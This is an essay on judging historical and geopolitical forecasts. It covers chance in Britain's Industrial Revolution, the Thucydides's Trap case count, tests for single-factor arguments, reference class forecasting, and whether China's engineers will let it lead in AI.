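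Invention depends partly on luck. Crafts took the spinning jenny and the water frame as the decisive inventions and imagined explaining their date with an equation:

Y = a + b₁X₁ + … + bₙXₙ + e

If the date of an industrial revolution depends on chance and on features of the economy such as wages or demand, the effect of each feature can't be estimated from the one Industrial Revolution that happened. Some of the features that historians praise in the English economy might have delayed the inventions. Because chance also matters, a country can industrialize first even when another country was more likely to.

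Crafts compared England's lead over France to a football result. Walsall, a small club, beat Arsenal, one of the strongest teams in England, 2–0 in the 1932–33 FA Cup, but nobody concludes that Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches. An early success can also lead to others, so England's large lead in 1790 need not mean that it had better odds than France in 1740.

France was not obviously behind Britain at that point. In figures that Crafts reproduced from Rostow, income per head grew by 27 percent in France and 29 percent in Britain between 1700 and 1780. France granted more patents than Britain in the first half of the eighteenth century, and French inventors came close to building a spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. Crafts claimed only that the usual inference from the result was unsafe, not that the Industrial Revolution was pure accident or that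 France had been more likely to win.

Crafts goes slightly too far in writing that the result is no evidence of the odds beforehand, because even a single result is weak evidence. A historian who thought it equally plausible that England's chance was 70 percent or 30 percent should, after learning that England was first, consider the higher figure more than twice as likely as the lower one. We know that Walsall was the weaker team because both clubs played many other matches, and historians need to find equivalent evidence about England's chances.

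Rostow replied in 1978 that one can still look for factors that made England more likely than France to be first. The historian David Landes later suggested that Crafts was mainly being provocative. The economist Chris Blattman has also wondered whether Britain's lead might be "all in the error term". He expects historians to answer that Britain had several inventors of the steam engine, so its lead did not depend on one person's luck. That answer is somewhat persuasive, because Newcomen's engine came half a century before the jenny and so cannot have resulted from Britain's success in cotton.

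In Robert Allen's fuller explanation, high wages and cheap coal gave British inventors an incentive that French inventors lacked. Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, gives the example of the French glassworks at Saint-Gobain, whose director thought the English could never compete in plate glass because their workers ate so much meat and drank so much beer. He was right that English wages were high, but coal cut the English works' fuel costs to a sixth of the French level.

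Allen's main test case is the spinning jenny. In *The Industrial Revolution in miniature*, he calculates that the machine was profitable in Britain but not in France or India, and concludes that it was worth the cost of developing only in Britain. *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, by Gragnolati and colleagues, disputes the calculation. Pseudoerasmus (2016), in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen’s theory of the Industrial Revolution*, explains that Allen assumed households would use the faster machine to work fewer hours and spin the same amount of yarn. If they had spun more and earned more, the jenny would have paid in France too. Allen replied that the evidence on working hours fits his assumption for British households. French attempts to build a spinning machine in the 1740s and 1750s are a problem for his argument, because the inventors evidently thought it worth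 the trouble.

Allen's theory is still a better response to Crafts than a list of English virtues, because it relies on prices that other scholars can check and the calculation could have contradicted it. If the theory is right, Britain was more likely than France to industrialise first, but not certain to. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth later tried to estimate such odds by simulating an economy many times. They found that France had a reasonable chance of industrialising early and that China had very little.

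Writers often treat Britain as both a winner and a model for other countries. In *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, O’Brien objects that scholars turned the history of one well-endowed island into a general pattern for economic development. If Crafts is even partly right, a government that copies what Britain had in 1760 may copy things that made no difference.

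### Twelve wars in sixteen cases

The political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known recent forecast based on a set of precedents. He calls the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one "Thucydides's Trap," after the Greek historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and the fear it caused in Sparta. The *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, compiled by Allison's project at Harvard's Belfer Center, lists 16 such rivalries over the past five centuries, 12 of which ended in war. The obvious inference is that the United States and China have about a 75 percent chance of war.

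That figure is imprecise even if one accepts every case. If the 16 rivalries were independent draws from a stable process, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 48 to 93 percent. But they are not independent, since the Hapsburg dynasty appears in three of the first five cases. The result also depends heavily on which of Allison's cases one thinks most resemble the present.

| Reference class | Rivalries | Wars | Share |
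|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 cases | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| Began after 1900 | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Since the end of the Second World War | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Both sides had nuclear weapons | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The last row, arguably the closest match to the United States and China, contains only the Cold War. One case cannot support a forecast of zero percent, and the first row cannot support a forecast of 75 percent either.

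Allison's team anticipated the charge of selection bias. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* explains that the researchers took their cases from standard histories and relied on *The New Cambridge Modern History* where these differed. They aimed to include "the entire universe of cases" instead of a sample, and argued that this would avoid selection bias. They also invited readers to propose additions.

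This defence is sound only if it is clear which cases belong in the universe. A New York University group that replicated the study found that the project never formally defined "rising" and "ruling" powers. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, also criticises the unclear definitions, along with omitted variables and selection bias. For example, the project counts Sweden as the rising power and the Hapsburgs as the ruling one when Sweden entered the Thirty Years' War in 1630. But by the project's own account, the Hapsburg army had just reached the Baltic and was planning a fleet there, which alarmed the Swedish king. Another historian could describe the same events as an established empire expanding towards a smaller neighbour.

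The sources may also have biased the sample toward rivalries that ended in war. They include Jack Levy's *War in the Modern Great Power System*, and historians of any period write more about rivalries that led to war than about those that faded. If peaceful rivalries are more likely to be missing, the war rate of 12 out of 16 is too high. The project also has no comparison group of great powers whose relative strength was not changing. European great powers often fought one another in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and if stable pairs fought as often as shifting ones, the shift in power would not explain the wars.

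*Thucydides’ Trap or Alliance Trap?* makes Venn's point in modern terms. A frequency among 16 rivalries is a probability for a class of events, and applying it to one rivalry requires great caution.

Allison replies that he never meant to calculate odds. According to the Belfer Center's page about his book *Destined for War*, the point is "not to predict the future but to prevent it". The book also discusses the objection that its data set is too small for statistics. A warning does not need a precise probability, and historical cases can show how leaders blundered into wars without showing how often this happens. But the same page calls war the most likely outcome when a rising power threatens a ruling one, and *War with China* quotes Allison as writing that a war is "much more likely than most of us are willing to allow". These are claims about odds, and the count of 12 in 16 is the main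 evidence for them.

If the project's purpose is to help prevent war, its four peaceful cases should be the most useful. Portugal and Spain avoided war in the 1490s partly because both had recently fought an exhausting one, but the project gives more weight to the pope, who could threaten either king with excommunication.

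## Tests for an argument that one factor decides

Single-factor arguments are sometimes right. When American companies had chips but no powered buildings to put them in, only electricity could get the chips running. But the Soviet Union held the Heartland for forty years without gaining command of Eurasia. The two cases differ in how easily people could replace the factor, how long they had to replace it, how broad the claim was, and whether everything else needed was already in place.

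### When one factor can decide

Economists describe the difference with two kinds of production formula. In one, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, inputs work only in fixed proportions, so the scarcest input sets the output. If each unit of output needs an amount a of input X and an amount b of input Y, then

Output = the smaller of X/a and Y/b

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips that need 2 kilowatts each, and a grid connection of 150 megawatts. It has enough power to run only 75,000 of the chips, so buying 50,000 more would add no computing capacity. Another 50 megawatts would start the 25,000 idle chips, but the 50 megawatts after that would add nothing.

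In the other formula, inputs replace each other:

Output = X/a + Y/b

Grid electricity and electricity from on-site generators can replace each other. A company that loses 50 megawatts of one can buy 50 megawatts of the other, though it may pay more. Neither source alone decides how many chips run.

Most real inputs fall between these extremes. In Cotra's formula, software progress is the square root of research work times compute, so a laboratory with half its rival's compute needs twice the research work to keep up.

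A factor can decide an outcome when four conditions hold. It has no good substitute, as charcoal had none in British ironmaking until coke replaced it. The period is too short for people to find one, as in a six-month blockade of Taiwan's chip factories. The outcome is narrow, like the number of chips running in Virginia next year, which depends on far fewer things than America's influence over other governments does. The other inputs are already in place, as when chips sit unused in American warehouses for lack of power.

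### Seven tests

A reader can check most single-factor arguments with the following tests, in this order.

1. State the outcome, the date and the measure. Without them an advocate can claim success whatever happens. Gleditsch (2022), in *One without the Other?*, an address to scholars of international relations, recalls a Norwegian children's song in which berry pickers hear leaves rustle and one announces that "it is certain that it could possibly be a cow". (It is their own dog.) Even a dated forecast can fail this test. In 2008 Bryan Caplan and Raphael Frank bet on whether terrorism and riots would kill more than 500 people in France in the next ten years. When the time came, Caplan counted 256 deaths. Frank counted more than 500 by including an airliner that its co-pilot had crashed on French soil and many people killed by the police.

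2. Say which grade of claim it is: that the factor matters, is necessary, is the binding constraint, is sufficient, or decides the contest. Each needs different evidence.

3. Name the reference class before counting, and include the failures. A written rule makes survivorship bias harder to commit. The International Crisis Behavior project, a data set that begins after the First World War, counts a crisis when leaders see a serious threat, have little time to respond and face a real possibility of fighting. Its list therefore contains the crises that fizzled out. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, reports that roughly a quarter of those since 1945 involved no violence at all.

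4. Trace the conversion step by step. Kitchen wants analysts to explain how well a statistic captures the resource, and then what effect the resource can have, under what conditions and at what cost. Long chains are fragile. An argument with five steps, each 80 percent likely if the earlier ones hold, has only a 33 percent chance of being right as a whole. Kitchen thinks decision-makers often misjudge the last step, what they can do with an advantage, and recommends war games to rehearse it. Using an advantage can also weaken it. American sanctions that exploited the dollar's central place in finance prompted calls for other ways to pay.

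5. Ask what would have happened without the factor. Fogel did this for the railways by planning the canals that Americans would have dug instead. The advocate should describe the alternative before the result is known, because it is easy to invent a helpful one later. Gleditsch cites a finding by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that experts whose forecasts fail often change history in their imagination until they were almost right.

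6. Repeat the count with other reasonable reference classes. The chance that two countries picked at random will fight this year is close to zero. Among crises since 1945, about 42 percent led to serious clashes or full-scale war. The figure is 61 percent for crises that opened with violence and 19 percent for those that opened with a mobilisation or show of force. All these numbers are correct, and a forecaster who quotes only one should explain why it fits best.

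7. Say what would count against the claim. This includes false alarms. The economist Paul Samuelson joked that "Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions". Someone who forecasts a rival's victory every year will eventually be right if the rival ever wins.

### How far a precedent should move belief

An argument can pass all these tests and still justify only a small change of mind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 60 percent of past leaders had some factor and that 40 percent of comparable states that did not lead had it too. Someone who gave a country an even chance of leading, and then learned that it had the factor, should now put the chance at

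(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.60

The rule is simpler in odds, where the new odds are the old odds multiplied by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A country that began with a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1.5 to 9, or a chance of about 14 percent.

In a contest between two countries, it also matters whether the rival has the factor. Assume that exactly one of them will lead, that they start with equal chances, and that only country A has the factor. If A is the future leader, the chance of this pattern is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If B is, the chance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A's chance of leading is then 0.36/0.52, or 69 percent. If both have the factor, A's chance returns to 50 percent.

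Historical percentages also rest on few cases. If the 60 percent came from three of five leaders and the 40 percent from four of ten other states, a historian who counted one of those other states as a leader would change the 60 percent to 50 or 67 percent, depending on that state's outcome.

Writers who argue from history usually sound much surer than this. Moving from an even chance to 95 percent takes a likelihood ratio of 19, which a factor would have if 95 percent of leaders had it and only 5 percent of the others did. The historical evidence for coal, coastlines and leading sectors is all far weaker than that.

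### Forecasters with one big idea

Tetlock studied how well people who are that sure predict events. Starting in the 1980s, he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living, and he published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many questions had three possible answers, such as whether something would rise, fall or stay about the same. On average, the experts did little better than someone who knew nothing and gave each answer a one-third chance.

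Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Hedgehogs explained most events with one idea. They gave more extreme probabilities than foxes and were less accurate, especially on long-range questions in their own speciality, where they had the most material for defending their idea.

The hedgehogs sometimes foresaw a dramatic change that foxes thought unlikely, but they also raised many false alarms. Statistical models that extrapolated from past data did better than either group. Tetlock's results therefore count against people who fit everything to one idea, but they do not rule out a short formula whose author applies it consistently and scores its predictions honestly. He used a questionnaire about how people thought to identify hedgehogs, so his study did not test any particular theory of national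 power.

Gleditsch reports that Tetlock and his colleagues later found that forecasts improve when people break a problem into parts, consider several scenarios and adjust their first estimate as evidence arrives. Adjusting the estimate means repeating the calculation above with each new piece of evidence.

### Reference class forecasting in large projects

Planners of railways and bridges have tried to make counting past cases routine. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky noticed that people planning a project think hard about its details and neglect how similar projects turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, developed their remedy into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner lists how far finished projects of the same kind exceeded their estimates, then uses the list to set a budget whose risk of overrun the sponsor will accept.

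Flyvbjerg and his colleagues found that, across 258 transport projects, rail cost on average 45 percent more than estimated, bridges and tunnels 34 percent more, and roads 20 percent more. Guidance written for the British government in 2004 used such records to recommend adding 40 percent to a railway's estimate if the sponsor would accept an even chance of overspending, and 57 percent if the sponsor would accept only a one-in-five chance.

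One early use was in Edinburgh, where planners put the base cost of a second tram line at £255 million and added a quarter for risk, for a total of about £320 million. The procedure gave £400 million. The city later changed its plans, and in 2014 it opened a single, shortened line that had cost £776 million. This was 42 percent over the £545 million budget, close to the average overrun for rail. In 2016 the project-management researchers Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke compared the procedure with the usual methods on real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time.

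Reference class forecasting works for railways because builders have finished hundreds of comparable projects and can measure each overrun in money. Writers on great powers have perhaps half a dozen leading powers to compare, and they disagree about which ones belong on the list. They can still write down the class of comparable cases first, but they cannot expect a figure as precise as 57 percent.

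### Will China lead in AI because it trains the most engineers?

The claim that talent decides which country leads became common in 2025 and 2026, and it is a good one to try the tests on. The Brookings commentary *Why China is winning in tech* calls the conditions that produce technical talent, rather than chips or subsidies, the core of the competition with China. *The 2026 US Talent Report*, from the Hoover Institution, holds that scientists, engineers, researchers and founders determine which countries lead. According to Asia Times, Nvidia's Jensen Huang cited China's research talent as well as its energy when he predicted that China would win the AI race, though he later softened the prediction.

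The Brookings commentary does not define "leading" or give a date. A testable version of its claim might be that on 31 December 2030 a Chinese company will have held first place for six months on a named index of models that the public can use.

The measure of "most engineers" also needs settling. STEM in the table stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Measure | China | United States | Ratio |
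|---|---|---|---|
| STEM bachelor's degrees, 2020 | 1.7 million | 500,000 | 3.4 |
| STEM graduates, 2020, on a wider count | 3.57 million | 820,000 | 4.4 |
| Active AI researchers | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 |
| Share of leading AI authors who work there, 2025 | 41% | 34% | 1.2 |

The bachelor's degrees and the count of researchers come from 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a *Washington Post* article. The wider count of graduates comes from Fortune (2025). The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, puts China's yearly output of engineers and scientists at about eight times America's. China has about four times as many people as America, so by the first row's figures it trains slightly fewer per person. All these counts also combine people who could work on AI with others, such as engineers who build dams. The US Council of Economic Advisers'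 *AI Talent Report* (2025) first separates people who develop models from people who make the hardware.

One test of the argument that engineers decide who leads in AI is how strong a claim it makes. No country could lead without engineers, but a country need not train its own. People on temporary visas earned 59 percent of American doctorates in computer science in 2021, according to Brookings. Training the most engineers is not sufficient either. China has produced more STEM doctorates a year than the United States since 2007, according to ITIF (2025), an American think tank, yet American companies have built the leading models since then. The argument could still claim that engineers will decide the contest from now on. Its supporters can fairly answer that a doctoral student takes years to become an experienced researcher, so a lead in training should take effect late.

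The reference class is states that trained more engineers or scientists than their rivals. It includes the United States, which trained ordinary mechanical engineers widely around 1900 and rose, and the Soviet Union, which trained very large numbers of scientists and fell. Brookings supports its case with DeepSeek and Manus, two successful companies whose core teams mostly studied in China, but a fair count would also include the Chinese AI companies that failed with equally well-trained staff.

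*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in September 2026, provides the best evidence on conversion. It traced more than 10,000 researchers whose papers were accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 57 percent had taken their first degree in China and 13 percent in the United States, but only 41 percent worked in China, while 34 percent worked in the United States. Three years earlier, 46 percent had worked in the United States and 27 percent in China. China now keeps 69 percent of the researchers it trains, up from 57 percent, but it still had a net loss of 1,729, while the United States had a net gain of 2,145. The sample may miss many of the people who build the strongest models, because it covers only one conference and companies that keep their methods secret publish little there.

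Researchers who stay in China still need employers, chips and some freedom. Simon (2026) argues in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* that talent becomes an advantage only inside institutions that can turn skill into knowledge and products. He lists administrative burdens and weak links between universities and industry among China's obstacles. More than a fifth of young people in Chinese cities were out of work at one point in 2023, so China was not employing everyone it had educated.

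Cotra's formula gives a rough answer to the counterfactual. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, estimates in the Hoover Institution's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If both countries did the same amount of research work, Chinese software would improve at 1/√7, or 38 percent, of the American pace. If research work is proportional to the number of active AI researchers, China does 3.6 times as much and its pace rises to 72 percent. With the conference's ratio of 1.2, its pace is only 42 percent. So engineers could help explain why Chinese laboratories have stayed close, but they would not be enough to put them ahead.

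That answer assumes that research work and compute count equally. If research work counted for 60 percent and compute for 40, China's 3.6-fold advantage in research work would almost exactly cancel America's sevenfold advantage in compute, and any higher weight on research work would make China faster. On the conference's ratio, that weight would have to exceed 90 percent for China to be faster. Nobody knows the true weight, and believers and sceptics should concentrate on it.

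Other classes of contest have other winners. The Lowy Institute says Chinese technicians spent nearly a decade learning to purify dysprosium, a rare earth, and China became the only source of the ultra-pure metal used in capacitors for Nvidia's chips. Skilled people probably did decide that contest, which was narrow and had few other entrants. Rogan (2026), in *America's capital markets offer the key AI advantage over China*, picks money as the factor and reaches the opposite forecast about AI. Fortune (2026) reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. China is ahead in engineers and electricity, and the United States in capital and chips, so the forecast depends largely on which factor the writer picks.

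The engineers claim would be weaker if China's share of leading researchers rose, say above 50 percent by 2028, while Chinese models lagged American ones by as much as before or more. It would be stronger if the lag shrank despite a widening gap in compute. Wang has publicly revised his own view in response to similar evidence. He used to think that China, which he calls an engineering state, was better placed in the long run, but he changed his mind over the past year, mainly because the compute gap kept widening and he expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to become competitive.

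These answers support a much weaker claim than the headline. China's engineers are a real advantage, and more of them are staying, but the forecast that they will decide who leads in AI depends on how much engineers matter relative to other factors, which is unknown, and on a supply of chips that China does not have.

### When a government cannot wait

A minister can run through the tests in days. This matters because power stations and engineers take years to produce, so the government may be unable to wait until 2030 to learn which theory was right. Gleditsch points out that any recommendation contains a prediction about its consequences. A minister who acts at once has therefore still made a forecast, and would do better to write it down and keep it separate from the question of what the government wants.

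Some measures are worth taking whatever the answer. Decades of underinvestment have left the American grid exposed to extreme weather, according to Fortune, so stronger lines and faster connections would be useful even if electricity had no effect on who leads in AI. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this changes the decision. Suppose that improving the grid costs 3 units, and is worth 10 if electricity decides the contest and 4 if it does not. Power stations that only AI companies would use cost 5, and are worth 20 if electricity decides and nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that the theory is right, the expected gains are

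Grid: 10p + 4(1 − p) − 3 = 6p + 1

Power stations for AI only: 20p − 5

The grid is profitable at any value of p. The special power stations lose money unless p is above 25 percent, and they are more profitable than the grid only when p is above about 43 percent. The minister can start on the grid today and needs to test the theory only before ordering the power stations.

This reasoning supports a grid programme only up to the size that homes, factories and electric cars would justify on their own. Beyond that, customers may pay for lines to data centres that were never built, or that stand mostly idle like some in western China.

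If the factor is engineers, better mathematics teaching is a relatively safe investment, like the grid, because nearly every industry employs people who can calculate. Keeping Chinese students out of American universities is much riskier. It makes sense only if what they take home outweighs what they contribute, and Simon reports that 83 percent of the Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering in 2017–19 were still in the United States in 2023.
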